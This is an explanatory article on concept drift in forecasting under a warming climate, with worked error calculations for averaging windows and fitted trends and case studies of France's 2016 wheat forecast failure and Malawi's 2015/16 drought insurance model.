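# AI decision systems when the environment drifts steadily and past data mislead

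## How steady change makes past data misleading

Many decisions about crops, insurance and water rely on systems that find patterns in past weather, harvests or river flows and apply them to future seasons. This method assumes stationarity, which means that the probabilities behind the data do not change over time. A stationary climate still has droughts, floods and record frosts, but the odds of each stay the same. In such a climate, old records are as useful as new ones, and a longer record gives a better estimate.

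Steady drift is change that keeps moving in one direction, and a warming climate is the standard example. In *A half-century of climate change in major agricultural regions*, Lobell and Di Tommaso (2025) compared 50 years of warming on cropland with normal year-to-year variation. The warming exceeded two standard deviations, or twice the typical yearly departure from the mean, on 45 percent of the summer crop area and 32 percent of the winter crop area. Dwyer (2025) reported in *Global wheat yields would be '10%' higher without climate change* that the average growing season is now warmer than more than 80 percent of the seasons of 50 years ago. But wheat areas in the northern Great Plains and central Canada cooled slightly over the same period, so a correction copied from elsewhere would make forecasts there worse.

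Water planners have long argued about whether to stop assuming stationarity, the idea that the statistical properties of a system stay the same over time. The harm this assumption does depends largely on how fast the system drifts relative to the noise around the drift.

### Drift, jumps, cycles and noise

Machine-learning researchers call such changes concept drift. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) define a "concept" as the joint probability distribution of a system's inputs and the outcomes it predicts, and drift as any difference in that distribution between two times. They measure drift by its magnitude, which is how far the distribution has moved from where it started, and its path length, which is the total distance it has travelled. The two are equal when change keeps to one direction, but in a cycle the path length keeps growing while the magnitude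 returns to zero.

Maize fields in Zhongjiang County, in Southwest China, show steady drift. From 1990 to 2025, the mean growing-season temperature there rose by about 0.05°C a year, and the number of June and July days above 35°C rose by 0.39 a year, according to *Phased regulatory mechanism of sowing date-meteorological factor interaction on maize yield formation*. A jump happens almost at once, as when a district opens an irrigation canal and rainfall matters much less to its yields from the next season. El Niño, the warming of the equatorial Pacific that returns every few years, is an irregular cycle. *Global warming increases the risk of crop yield failures* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects crop failures with climate oscillations. A hailstorm that flattens one farm's wheat in July is noise, because it doesn't help predict what will happen the following July.

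Each kind of change calls for a different treatment of old data. After the canal opens, earlier records lose most of their value, while later ones keep theirs. Data from the last El Niño may be the best guide to the next one, however old they are. With pure noise, every year counts equally, and a system that reacts to the hailstorm performs worse. Under steady drift, data lose value gradually as they age, so no year is worthless or quite up to date, and there is no natural cutoff.

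The formal definitions don't quite fit this last situation. Webb and colleagues define incremental drift as steady progress from one stable concept toward the next, but a warming climate has no new stable state in sight, so there is no end point to measure progress against.

### Input shift and relationship change

Drifts also differ in what changes. Let X be the inputs a system observes, such as temperature and rainfall, and Y the outcome, such as crop yield. An input shift (also called covariate shift) is a change in P(X), how often each situation occurs, while P(Y | X), how likely each outcome is in a given situation, stays the same. For example, a maize field undergoes input shift if it has more days above 35°C every decade but each such day does the same damage as before.

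A relationship change, or real concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X) itself. *Growing climatic sensitivity of U.S. agriculture linked to technological change* (Ortiz-Bobea, Knippenberg and Chambers, 2018) combined state-level measures of farm productivity with climate data for 1960 to 2004 and found that Midwestern agriculture was growing more sensitive to climate, so the same bad summer would do more damage late in the period than early on. The paper attributes this to the growing sensitivity of unirrigated cereals and oilseeds and to Midwestern states specialising more in crops.

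That second reason shows a limit of the classification, because the kind of drift a system faces depends partly on what it observes. Specialisation is an input shift for a model that takes the mix of farm products as one of its inputs, but a relationship change for a model that takes only the weather.

Input shift can harm predictions when a model is wrong about some inputs, as most models are. IEEE's *Concept drift*, an overview of the field, describes relationship change as the case that harms predictions, because the right answer for a given input changes only then. That reasoning holds only for a model that is already right everywhere. A yield model trained on summers with hardly any days above 35°C can do little more than guess how such days affect yield. Those days are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the guess matters more every year as input shift makes them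 more common.

### Small shifts and extreme years

When an average drifts steadily, extreme events become more common faster than the size of the drift suggests. Suppose that summer temperatures follow a bell curve and that a crop fails in any summer more than two standard deviations above the mean. The chance of failure is 2.3 percent, or about one summer in 44, so a thirty-year record will contain fewer than one such summer on average. If the mean rises by one standard deviation while the crop's threshold and the spread of temperatures stay the same, the threshold is only one standard deviation above the new mean. The chance of failure is then 15.9 percent, or about one summer in six, which is seven times as high as before. Rarer events increase by a larger factor. With the same shift, the chance of passing a threshold that was three standard deviations above the mean rises from 0.13 percent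 to 2.3 percent, a factor of 17.

*Extreme weather* (Stephenson, Garrett and Domingo, 2025) shows that the average daily maximum temperature at Heathrow airport rose by 1.4°C between 1960–1991 and 1992–2023. The average number of days above 25°C rose by 60 percent, from 18.6 to 29.8 a year. There were at least 30 such days in 6 of the first 32 years and in 14 of the next 32.

The spread can drift along with the mean. Hotter and drier conditions are making maize, soybean and sorghum yields vary more from year to year, according to UBC Magazine's *Climate change is making rollercoaster harvests the new normal*. In the bell-curve example, widening the spread by a fifth would raise the 15.9 percent to about 20 percent.

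### How much of the past to average

The simplest forecast from records is a climatology, which uses only the historical average or median for the time of year. Weather services publish such averages as "climate normals", and the World Meteorological Organization's standard is a plain 30-year average. Proietti and Giovannelli (2025) explain in *On the Estimation of Climate Normals and Anomalies* that the organisation chose 30 years mainly because no more data existed when it first made the recommendation, and that under global warming these normals tend to be colder than the current climate.

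Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends*, worked out the error when a forecaster uses the average of the last n years to estimate next year's mean. In their simple model, each year's value is a straight trend plus noise. The trend has slope b, and the noise has standard deviation s and is assumed for now to be independent from year to year.

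The noise partly cancels in the average and leaves a squared error of s²/n, which shrinks as n grows. But the average also lags. It describes the middle of the window, the stretch of recent data that the forecaster keeps, and the middle lies (n+1)/2 years before next year. In that time the mean has moved by b(n+1)/2. The expected squared error is therefore

s²/n + b²(n+1)²/4.

If s = 1 and b = 0.05, both measured in degrees, temperatures rise by half a degree per decade against year-to-year noise of one degree. Livezey and colleagues regard this ratio of slope to noise as realistic for winter temperatures in parts of the western United States. Over 50 years the warming adds up to 2.5 standard deviations, in line with what Lobell and Di Tommaso found on much of the world's cropland. The last column of the table gives the error of a different method, a straight line fitted to the same years.

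| Years of data (n) | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total error of the average | Error of a fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

The best average uses about nine years. Adding 21 older years, all measured perfectly, makes the squared error more than three and a half times as large. Nearly all of that error is lag, which does not cancel out over time. The thirty-year average is 0.78 degrees too cold for next year, and even if the forecaster keeps updating it, it will on average be too cold by the same amount the year after.

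A user might not notice the problem for a long time, because next year's temperature has noise of its own, with a variance of 1, which no method can remove. Including this noise, the squared error is 1.63 with thirty years of data and 1.17 with nine, a gap that is easy to miss in a handful of seasons. But a planner who trusts the thirty-year average will underestimate the chance of extremes, even if they know the noise variance exactly. They will put the chance of a year at least two degrees above that average at 2.3 percent, when the true chance is 11 percent.

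Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives n²(n+1) = 2s²/b², so the best window depends only on the ratio of noise to slope. With a slope of 0.01, the best window is 27 years, so the thirty-year convention is nearly right. Real noise also tends to persist, with warm years following warm years, so each extra year adds less new information. For a correlation of 0.2 between successive years, Livezey and colleagues put the best window for estimating the current mean at 11 years instead of nine or ten.

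All of this also applies outside climate. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives an error bound of the same form for choosing window lengths in learning algorithms, with one term for statistical error and another for drift error.

### Extrapolating the trend

Instead of averaging, the forecaster can fit a straight line to the n years and extend it to next year. If the trend really is straight, the line has no lag, so b drops out of the formula and the expected squared error is

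s²(4n+2)/(n(n−1)).

A trend line fitted to thirty years of data has an error of 0.14, slightly lower than that of the best average. With nine years of data, its error is 0.53, three times that of the plain average of the same years. Nine noisy years give an estimate of the slope with a standard error of 0.13, more than twice the true slope of 0.05, so the line may well point the wrong way. The line needs 25 years of data to beat the nine-year average, so it depends on the old records that make an average less accurate.

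If the data have no trend, fitting one makes the estimate worse. A thirty-year average of stationary data has an error of 0.03, while a fitted line still has an error of 0.14.

Proietti and Giovannelli start from the average and add only a fraction of the trend correction, between zero and one. This leaves some lag but adds less noise than the full correction. In the worked example, the best fraction is about 0.85 with thirty years of data and about 0.13 with nine. With thirty years, using the best fraction reduces the error from 0.14 to 0.12. Computing the best fraction, like computing the best window, requires the true slope, but the forecaster has only an estimate of it.

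These figures are all for forecasts one year ahead. Over longer periods, the best method depends on whether the trend continues. If it does, the thirty-year line estimates the mean ten years ahead with an error of 0.30, compared with 0.60 for the nine-year average and 1.53 for the thirty-year average. If the trend stops the day the forecast is made, the line's error rises to 0.55, almost the same as the thirty-year average's 0.56, while the nine-year average's error falls to 0.15.

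Trends sometimes speed up or level off. In China's main cropping regions, the rate of warming rose from 0.11°C per decade before the 1980s to 0.41°C afterwards, according to *Changes in the Potential Multiple Cropping System in Response to Climate Change*. A line fitted to the earlier years would have been 0.6°C too low after two decades. In an example from Livezey and colleagues, late-winter temperatures in north-central Montana rose in the late 1970s and then seemed to level off.

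Livezey and colleagues therefore warn against fitting lines to arbitrary stretches of data. US trend lines that start in 1976 or 1977 begin with two winters of record cold in the east and unusual warmth in the west, so they tend to overstate the warming of the east. Livezey and colleagues instead look beyond the local record to large-scale temperatures, which changed little from about 1940 to the mid-1970s and then rose roughly in a straight line. They fit a "hinge" that is flat until 1975 and sloped afterwards, using the older years to estimate the starting level. With independent noise, the hinge's standard error stays within half of s for 14 years ahead, compared with 7 for a plain thirty-year line. If successive years have a correlation of 0.3, those horizons shrink to 4 years for the hinge and 1 for the line. Extrapolation therefore helps only when there is enough data and the trend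 continues, and the local record cannot guarantee either.

### Four responses

A system can detect steady drift by comparing recent errors or inputs with older ones and raising an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. *An overview of concept drift applications*, by Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama, describes systems that drop their old training data after such an alarm and relearn from the latest. Slow drift is hard to detect this way. In the worked example, each year's change is a twentieth of the noise, and a crop forecaster gets only one harvest a year to check against.

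A system can also discard old data routinely, without waiting for an alarm. The nine-year average does this, but its estimates are noisier and always lag behind the current value.

Forecasting the drift removes the lag if the forecast is right. Webb and colleagues count only regular cycles as inherently predictable, because a system can infer their fixed period, while a trend has no such constant. A physical model can supply independent grounds for estimating a trend's slope. Lobell and Di Tommaso found that climate models would have predicted most of the past half-century's changes on cropland well, but would have greatly overestimated the warming of US farmland and underestimated how much the air would dry in most temperate regions. The second error may already have misled plant breeders and farmers who tried to exploit longer growing seasons with slower-maturing varieties (Stanford University,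 2025).

The remaining response is for the system to treat its own estimates as unreliable. A cautious system keeps its baseline policy, the existing rule for which action to take in each situation, unless it has strong evidence for another, or it defers the decision to a person or another system. Both are sensible when the estimates are poor, but neither is automatically safe under steady drift. The baseline policy was chosen to suit the old climate, so keeping it also assumes that the climate hasn't changed. The person or system that takes over the decision may be just as out of date if their experience comes from the same past decades.

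## The French wheat forecasts of 2016

In 2016 France, the largest wheat producer in the European Union, had its worst wheat harvest relative to trend in more than half a century. Public forecasters expected a roughly average crop until harvesting began. The loss was caused by a sequence of weather that hardly appeared in their records, and only part of that sequence had become more likely as the climate warmed.

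### How forecasters estimate yields

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has published crop forecasts for EU countries since 1993. As van der Velde, Baruth and colleagues explain in *In-season performance of European Union wheat forecasts during extreme impacts* (2018), an early forecast mostly extends the long-term trend in yields, because the weather so far is a poor guide to the harvest. Later in the season, analysts add readings from more than 4,000 weather stations and a ten-day weather forecast. They feed these into a crop model that simulates wheat growth on a grid of 25-kilometre squares.

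An analyst for each country then relates past yields to the weather and the simulated crop. One method is regression, which estimates how far yields departed from the trend when an indicator was high or low. Another averages the yields of the past years that most resemble the current one, giving the closest years the most weight. The analyst chooses the trend, the indicators and the method, and discusses the result with specialists in weather, satellite images and crop models before a supervisor checks it. An analyst who thinks the statistics are wrong can enter a "custom value" instead.

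Both methods learn from past yields, so they struggle to predict a loss larger than any on record. Van der Velde and colleagues looked at the worst, median and best wheat years of 25 countries between 1993 and 2013. By July, the forecasts for median years were within about 2 percent of the final yield, but those for the worst years were about 10 percent too high. Analysts usually anticipated drought losses two months ahead, because the crop model represents water shortage well. Losses from excess rain are harder to predict, since rain can flatten a crop late in the season or during the harvest.

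France had been one of the easier countries to forecast. Its final wheat forecasts had missed by an average of 0.22 tonnes per hectare, or about 3 percent.

### The forecasts and the harvest

The Joint Research Centre's June 2016 bulletin carried the headline "Fairly good yield outlook for the EU-28", with a less positive outlook for western Europe. Storms had already soaked the wheat fields of northern France, but analysts and traders still expected a French crop of 36.5 to 38.5 million tonnes, according to Reuters' *West Europe set for big wheat crop but French worries persist* (2016). On 12 July, the French agriculture ministry forecast 37 million tonnes.

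Just before the harvest, forecasts put the yield at 7.23 tonnes per hectare, close to the five-year average, as Ben-Ari, Boé and colleagues report in *Causes and implications of the unforeseen 2016 extreme yield loss* (2018). The official yield was 5.37 tonnes, according to FranceAgriMer (2017), the national farm-products agency. The forecast was nearly 1.9 tonnes too high, more than eight times the usual error.

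Estimates fell quickly once farmers started harvesting. By late July, private analysts expected 30 to 32 million tonnes or less, the grain-trade blogger Nogger reported in *EU Grains Consolidate Despite More Negative Estimates On France* (2016). The final figure was 27.6 million, down from 40.9 million in 2015. Early official estimates in FranceAgriMer's *Récolte 2016 de céréales à paille, colza et pois* (2016) put yields 10 to 20 percent below the previous year's in the west and 35 to 44 percent below in a large north-eastern area.

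Ben-Ari and colleagues studied the 27 departments, or administrative districts, that grow about two-thirds of French wheat. Yields there averaged 27.7 percent below trend. The largest previous loss since 1959 was about 16 percent, in the drought of 1976.

### A warm December and a wet spring

To find out what made 2016 different, Ben-Ari and colleagues collected yields and weather for each department from 1959 to 2016. They expressed each yield as a percentage above or below the long-term trend, to remove the rise due to better technology. They called a loss of more than 10 percent "severe" and one of more than 15 percent "extreme".

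The growing season had begun with the warmest December on record in all 27 departments. May brought more rain than any other May since 1959, and June had the least sunlight of any June. Such a season is a compound extreme, in which several conditions together cause damage that each alone might not.

Ben-Ari and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome, here a severe or an extreme loss. The main part of each model has the form

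log(p/(1−p)) = a + bD + cR + dDR,

where D is the number of December days with a maximum temperature between 0 and 10°C, R is rainfall from April to July, and a, b, c and d are numbers estimated from the data. The full models also include November rain, June minimum temperatures and an interaction between June temperatures and spring rain. Ben-Ari and colleagues chose the variables with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity.

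The term dDR lets the effect of a warm December depend on how wet the following spring is. The table gives the model's probability of a severe loss.

| | 20 cool December days | 10 cool December days |
|---|---|---|
| Average spring rain | 12% | 20% |
| Spring rain one standard deviation above average | 20% | 51% |

The odds of a loss are p/(1−p). Having ten fewer cool December days multiplies these odds by about 1.8 before an average spring and by about 4.2 before a wet one. Without the interaction term, the two factors would be the same.

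Ben-Ari and colleagues tested whether data from earlier years could have given a warning by refitting the models without 2016 and applying them to that season's weather. The estimated odds of an extreme loss were 35 times the prior odds, which were based on how often such losses had occurred before. The estimated probability rose from about 8 percent to an average of 71 percent.

Ben-Ari and colleagues point out that they selected the variables using data that included 2016, which a real forecaster could not have done. They also started from the conditions that had been unusual that season. The refit therefore shows only that someone who already knew which variables to watch could have seen the danger.

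The exact probabilities are also doubtful. Every extreme loss is also a severe one, so the probability of a severe loss should be at least as high as that of an extreme loss. Yet for 2016 the separate model for severe losses gave 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for extreme losses. Extreme losses are rare, and departments share much of their weather, so the data from 27 departments and 57 harvests contain few independent examples. Apart from 2016, the median department had an extreme loss in only two years, 1976 and 2003, both hot and dry.

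### Drift or coincidence

Steady drift partly explains the warm December. Using 13 climate models, Ben-Ari and colleagues estimated that the probability of a December with as few cool days as in 2015 rose from about 2 percent in the 1950s to about 6 percent in the 2010s. June nights were also warming, and the chance of minimum temperatures as high as in June 2016 rose from about 10 percent in 1951–1980 to about 30 percent around 2016. But Ben-Ari and colleagues found no noticeable trend in spring rain, the other main factor in the poor harvest.

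Spring rain at least as heavy as in 2016 occurred in about 7 percent of the seasons from 1959 to 2016. If spring rain is independent of December temperature, warming roughly tripled the chance of both extremes in one season, from about 0.14 percent (once in 700 years) to 0.42 percent (once in 240 years), but the combination remained rare.

Such a season may not stay rare as the climate warms. Ben-Ari and colleagues project that, under very high emissions, Decembers with so few cool days will be normal by 2070. If half of all Decembers were like that and spring rain did not change, the same calculation would give about one such season every 29 years.

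Warmer Decembers shift the inputs of a model that includes December weather, but for a model that uses only spring weather, they change the relationship between spring weather and yield. As warm Decembers became more common, the same wet spring would do more damage on average, and the second model's inputs would not show the cause.

Discarding old data would not have solved the problem. Since 1959, only the springs of 1983, 2000 and 2012 had overall conditions close to those of 2016, and a nine-year window ending in 2015 would have kept only 2012. Recent years are the best guide to how likely a warm December is, but a forecaster needs a long record to learn what happens when a very wet spring follows one.

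### Rain and cloud at flowering

Later field evidence suggests a larger role for the weather in late spring. *The extreme 2016 wheat yield failure in France* (Nóia Júnior, Deswarte and colleagues, 2023) draws on trials of 221 wheat varieties at eight research stations from 2014 to 2019. When the wheat flowered in 2016, the weight of the plants above ground was within 10 percent of normal. But flowering coincided with heavy cloud and, at one point, 54 hours of almost uninterrupted rain. The plants set up to 40 percent fewer grains than expected, and the grains were up to 30 percent lighter.

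Nóia Júnior and colleagues built 1,000 regression models from random selections of the trials to estimate how much each cause contributed to the loss. They replaced one 2016 condition at a time, such as sunlight, with its value from another year and measured how much the predicted loss changed. Low light around flowering accounted for 31 percent of the loss and waterlogged soil during grain filling for 26 percent.

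Nóia-Júnior, Martre and colleagues (2025), in *Past and future wheat yield losses in France's breadbasket*, repeated the exercise with a random forest trained on department yields from 1980 to 2019. A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The two studies divide the 2016 loss as follows.

| Cause | Field trials (2023) | Department yields (2025) |
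|---|---|---|
| Low light and waterlogging together | 57% | 80% |
| Heavy rain at flowering | 19% | 15% |
| Ear blight, a fungal disease of the grain head | 10% | 7% |
| Fungal leaf diseases | 11% | 2% |

The 2025 shares add up to 104 percent, so they are only approximate. The random forest reproduced the 2016 loss well, but this doesn't show that it could have forecast the loss. The main test left out one location at a time, so the training data still included the 2016 harvest at the other locations. When the test left out whole years instead, the typical error rose from 5 to 8 percent.

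These studies give the warm December a smaller role than Ben-Ari and colleagues do. Ben-Ari and colleagues doubt that it harmed the wheat directly, because the plants still got enough cold to develop normally by the end of winter. They hypothesize that the mild weather let parasites and fungi build up and that the wet spring then spread them. In the later studies, winter warmth acts mainly through leaf diseases, which account for only 11 or 2 percent of the loss.

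Neither approach settles the question. The 2023 regressions compared stations within the 2016 season. All of northern France had a warm December that season, so its effect could hardly show up in differences between stations. Ben-Ari and colleagues compared many years, but they chose their variables after the loss. *Simulating compound weather extremes responsible for critical crop failure* (Pfleiderer, Jézéquel and colleagues, 2021) describes the cause as not yet fully understood.

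The disagreement affects how much of the loss can be attributed to drift. If December warmth was essential, the risk had been rising for decades, but if rain and cloud at flowering would have ruined the crop anyway, 2016 was mostly bad luck. Projections do not resolve this. Under very high emissions, the 2023 study projects that extremely low yields will become five times as frequent by the end of the century, mainly because of disease, although waterlogging will become less common. The 2025 study projects that the share of years with such yields will rise from 5 to about 9 percent, but that there will be almost none if extra carbon dioxide boosts growth as much as the study assumes.

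### Why the experts made the same error

The experts knew about the rain. In June, customers of the consultancy ODA were reporting ear blight across much of France, but its analyst Paul Gaffet told Reuters that "we really don't know how to quantify it". On 8 July the European Commission noted the storms, flattened crops and disease, but still thought the EU might have its third bumper crop in a row, according to Reuters' *EU slashes rapeseed outlook but says soft wheat will be above average* (2016). The US Department of Agriculture had also discussed the French rain in June, but it lowered its forecast for EU wheat by only 0.6 percent in July, according to its *July 2016 WASDE Lockup Briefing* (2016). In August it cut the forecast by another 5.8 percent.

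Ben-Ari and colleagues suggest that the experts were confident because the wheat had grown unusually well by the end of winter and because they trusted fungicides to control disease. Both were reasonable grounds for confidence, given past harvests. In the field trials, the plants still had a normal weight at flowering, so much of the damage was to grain that had not yet formed.

The crop models had the same weakness. Nóia Júnior and colleagues ran one with the actual weather of 2016, and it still overestimated the yield because it did not account for disease, waterlogging or rain damage to flowers. The experts knew these things could happen, but like the models they had no comparable season from which to estimate the size of the loss. Replacing a model with an expert therefore offered little protection.

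Expert judgement can still improve a forecast. Of 36 extreme harvests van der Velde and colleagues examined, analysts forecast nine to within 5 percent, and in three of those nine the analyst had replaced the statistical result with a custom value. But experts may adjust too little. For Luxembourg's poor harvest of 2011, the analyst overrode the statistics and entered 5.82 tonnes per hectare, the lowest forecast on record for that country, but the actual yield was 5.54.

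Better evidence of the French loss was available before the official estimates fell. Monthly regional plant-health bulletins tracked disease, and other public reports tracked unusual water levels. By 14 July, early tests had shown "very badly damaged" barley, according to Dow Jones' *EU Soft White Wheat Production Forecast Trimmed* (2016). Ben-Ari recounts in a chapter of *Climate Extremes and Their Implications for Impact and Risk Assessment* (2020) that the first sign of a serious forecasting mistake was a map of yields that farmers had posted on Twitter while harvesting.

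Harvest reports avoid the models' main weakness because they measure the crop itself instead of inferring its yield from past seasons. But they come late and can be unrepresentative. The French harvest starts in the south, where the 2016 yields were satisfactory, so the earliest results could have been falsely reassuring.

Official forecasts could also weaken these warnings. In late July, when private analysts were already cutting their French estimates sharply, the Joint Research Centre raised its average wheat forecast for the whole EU from 6.07 to 6.10 tonnes per hectare. Wheat prices in Paris fell by €4.25 a tonne that day as the forecast eased fears of widespread losses (Nogger, 2016, *EU Grains Lower On Better Than Feared Yield Estimates*).

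### The wet season of 2024

France had another poor harvest in 2024, after a wet sowing season followed by disease, low temperatures and little sunlight. In June, the Joint Research Centre's *JRC MARS Bulletin* (2024) reported excess water in north-eastern France and lowered its forecast for EU soft wheat, but only to the five-year average. That forecast covers the whole EU, so it is weak evidence about the error for France.

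The French ministry's statistics service later put the national yield at 6.24 tonnes per hectare, well below its earlier estimates and 15.5 percent lower than in 2023, according to All About Feed's *France expects lowest wheat harvest in almost 40 years*. The yield was still higher than in 2016, but the total crop was one of the three smallest in 40 years, partly because the wet autumn and winter had kept farmers from sowing and reduced the wheat area by 10.8 percent.

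## Malawi's drought insurance model, 2015 to 2016

Malawi's drought insurance model failed even though its rainfall data were accurate. It estimated that the drought had affected 20,594 people, while the government and its partners counted 6.5 million who needed food aid. The model's largest known error was an outdated assumption about which varieties of maize farmers grew.

### Insurance that pays on a model's output

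Parametric insurance pays when an index, such as rainfall or the output of a model, passes a threshold set in the contract, whereas ordinary crop insurance pays for losses that an assessor has measured. Nobody has to inspect the fields, so the money can arrive quickly, and policyholders can't increase their payout by farming carelessly. The drawback is basis risk, the risk that the index doesn't match the real losses.

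The African Union set up African Risk Capacity in 2012 to help governments prepare for disasters, and its insurance company sells them parametric drought cover. Its model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite estimates of rainfall to estimate how many people a drought affects and the cost of helping them. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes the version Malawi used. The model assumed that farmers sowed maize as soon as 20 mm of rain fell within ten days. For each later ten-day period, it compared the available water with what the crop needed at that stage, carrying up to 50 mm of surplus rain into the next period. The result was a water requirements satisfaction index, which measures how much of the crop's water need was met over the season.

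Where this index fell below the median of the previous five seasons, the model used fixed data on population vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought affected. It then converted that number into a response cost. The policy's terms imply a cost of about $42 per person.

Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for the 2015/16 season. The policy would pay only if the model estimated that the drought affected more than 1.39 million people and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million. Reeves calculates that the policy covered about 27 percent of the cost above that threshold, up to a maximum payout of $30 million. The model estimated that the drought affected 20,594 people. Helping them at $42 each would cost less than $0.9 million, far below the threshold.

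### From the emergency to the payout

*2022 Payout Process Evaluation in Malawi* (Charlot and Mwamlima, 2024) reports that the insurer's team in Malawi began investigating the discrepancy in February 2016, before the harvest. In April the president declared a national emergency. In May the Malawi Vulnerability Assessment Committee, in which the government works with UN agencies, estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. It raised the estimate to 6.7 million in October. The model was also wrong about where people were affected. All of the 20,594 people it counted lived in two central districts, but the committee's fieldwork found that the south was worst affected.

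In May the insurer brought in researchers from the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources, who surveyed households to find the cause. The insurer and a Malawian working group finished recalibrating the model in September, and the model's estimate rose to about 2 million people. On 14 November the insurer announced a payout of about $8.1 million under an amended policy.

The payout arrived on 18 January 2017, nine months after the president declared the emergency, and families began to receive cash in March. In its plan for the insurance, Malawi had assumed a payout in May 2016 and food distribution by August. The payout covered about 2 percent of the cost of the whole response, which the government put at $395 million.

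### Ninety-day maize

When African Risk Capacity (2016) announced the payout, it explained that the surveys showed many farmers had switched in recent years to maize that ripens in 90 days. The model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days. Reeves reports that the university researchers found the quick hybrid varieties made up 60 percent of the maize planted.

A simplified calculation shows why the time maize takes to mature matters in a drought. Suppose that maize needs the same amount of water in every ten-day period, gets all of it in wet periods and none in dry ones, and can't draw on stored water. A 90-day variety grows for nine periods, so a dry spell lasting four periods leaves it with 5/9, or 56 percent, of the water it needs. A 130-day variety sown on the same day grows for thirteen periods and gets 9/13, or 69 percent, if rain returns after the dry spell. VOA's *Drought Insurance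 'An Experiment That Failed' in Malawi* reports that the faster-maturing maize died in the 2015/16 drought while the slower-maturing maize survived.

This was a relationship change, because the same rainfall now led to a different harvest. The insurer found that its satellite data agreed with Malawi's ground measurements, so checking the model's weather inputs could not have revealed the fault. A detector for growing errors would also have had little data, since this was Malawi's first season with the policy. The researchers found the fault by asking farmers what they had planted. A model that took the current mix of varieties as an input could have adjusted to the switch.

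Testing the model on past droughts could not have exposed the mistake and may have contributed to it. According to Reeves, the insurer suggested in an interim analysis that the mistake may have come from fitting the model to the outcomes of historic droughts instead of to current farming. If farmers mostly grew slow maize during those droughts, assuming slow maize would have improved the fit.

### Why farmers switched

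The available evidence suggests that farmers switched to hybrid maize because of yields, subsidies and official advice. Women farmers told Reeves that local varieties withstand drought better, but that people prefer hybrids when the rains are good because they yield more. They also said that their choice of seed depends on state subsidies and on guidance from government advisers and charities. Reeves argues that the switch should not have surprised the modellers, because the government and its foreign partners had strongly promoted hybrid maize. The interviews covered only two districts and don't measure how much each influence mattered.

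Farmers may also have been adapting to the climate. People interviewed for *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* (Poole, Anand and colleagues, 2024) said that climate change had shifted planting dates and that farmers sometimes had to wait until December for the rains. A later start would be a reason to choose quick maize, but neither report shows that farmers switched for this reason. The changes in climate and farming may therefore have had separate causes, in which case a climate forecast would not have predicted the change in farming.

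The policies that encouraged the switch have lasted. allAfrica's *Malawi* (2026) describes subsidy programmes that still distribute maize seed and fertiliser and reinforce the country's dependence on rain-fed hybrids.

### One outdated assumption or several defects

The insurer concluded that the model's "technical engine" was sound and that one outdated assumption about the crop had caused the error. It stressed that each country helps adapt the model to its own farming, and the chair of its board called for closer checks on the data that countries supply. The insurer said that the model gave "a reasonable representation of the situation on the ground" once the assumption was corrected.

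Reeves agrees that the maize assumption was the main reason the insurer refused to pay, but identifies further defects in the model, the data and the process. The model left out the effect of high temperatures on the crop's water use. The insurer acknowledged that the heat of 2015/16 had put the maize under more stress than the model estimated. In a warming climate, this omission would make the model underestimate drought damage by more each year. The model also ignored rising food prices and the after-effects of the previous year's floods and drought.

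The five-season benchmark caused a different problem. It defined what counted as a loss, so a run of dry years lowered the standard and made the next drought look normal. Because most of the previous five seasons had been drier than the historical average, the model classed 2015/16 as below normal in only two districts. According to Reeves, a ten-year benchmark would have increased the number of districts classed as below normal and the estimate of people affected.

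Two pieces of evidence count against the insurer's explanation that a single assumption was at fault. Reeves reports that the insurer had earlier run a test that changed the type of maize, which raised the estimate but not by enough to trigger a payout. The corrected estimate of 2 million people was also less than a third of the official count of 6.5 million. This second piece of evidence is weaker, because the official count included people who were hungry for reasons other than that season's rain, whom the policy did not cover.

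ActionAid was campaigning against this kind of insurance, but independent evaluators also found problems. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017) found that many people saw the late payout as a failure of both the model and the insurer's procedures. Some interviewees called the model a "black box", and several said that one employee, who later left, was the main person who understood its technical details. The insurer replied that more staff had since learned how it worked.

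### Later policies

Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016/17. It rejoined for 2020/21 with support from donors, after officials and experts had revised the model. By 2021/22, the model assumed 100-day maize. It no longer treated 20 mm of rain as enough for successful sowing unless more rain followed in the next two ten-day periods. It also calculated losses separately for four parts of the country. Malawian officials had good reason to want separate calculations, because an earlier drought contract based on a national average had never paid out. Enough rain had always fallen somewhere to offset a drought elsewhere.

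A severe drought soon tested the revised model. October 2021 to January 2022 was the driest such period in Malawi since 1970. Charlot and Mwamlima report that the model estimated 6.4 million people affected, while the official assessment found 3.82 million at risk of going short of food. The official count covers all causes of hunger, not only drought, so the model's estimate should have been lower. It was 68 percent higher, which suggests the revisions replaced a large underestimate with an overestimate.

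The policy paid its maximum of $14.25 million on a premium of $3 million. Aid generally reached families two to four weeks later than planned. Officials gave maize to 329,347 households instead of the roughly 67,000 planned, and shortened the aid by two months in the districts they had originally chosen.

Malawi received another $11.2 million after the El Niño drought of 2023/24, according to ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million*. It received $3.38 million for 2024/25, according to African Risk Capacity's *Government of Malawi receives an insurance payout from ARC Group* (2025). That sum included about $311,000 from a new policy that pays early in the season if the first rains fail. African Risk Capacity said this money would help 3,255 households replant with drought-tolerant crops and grow winter crops. But the government held it until the main payout arrived,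 according to Zodiak's *Malawi Yet to Use US$311,000 ARC Payout*, so the households did not get help any sooner.

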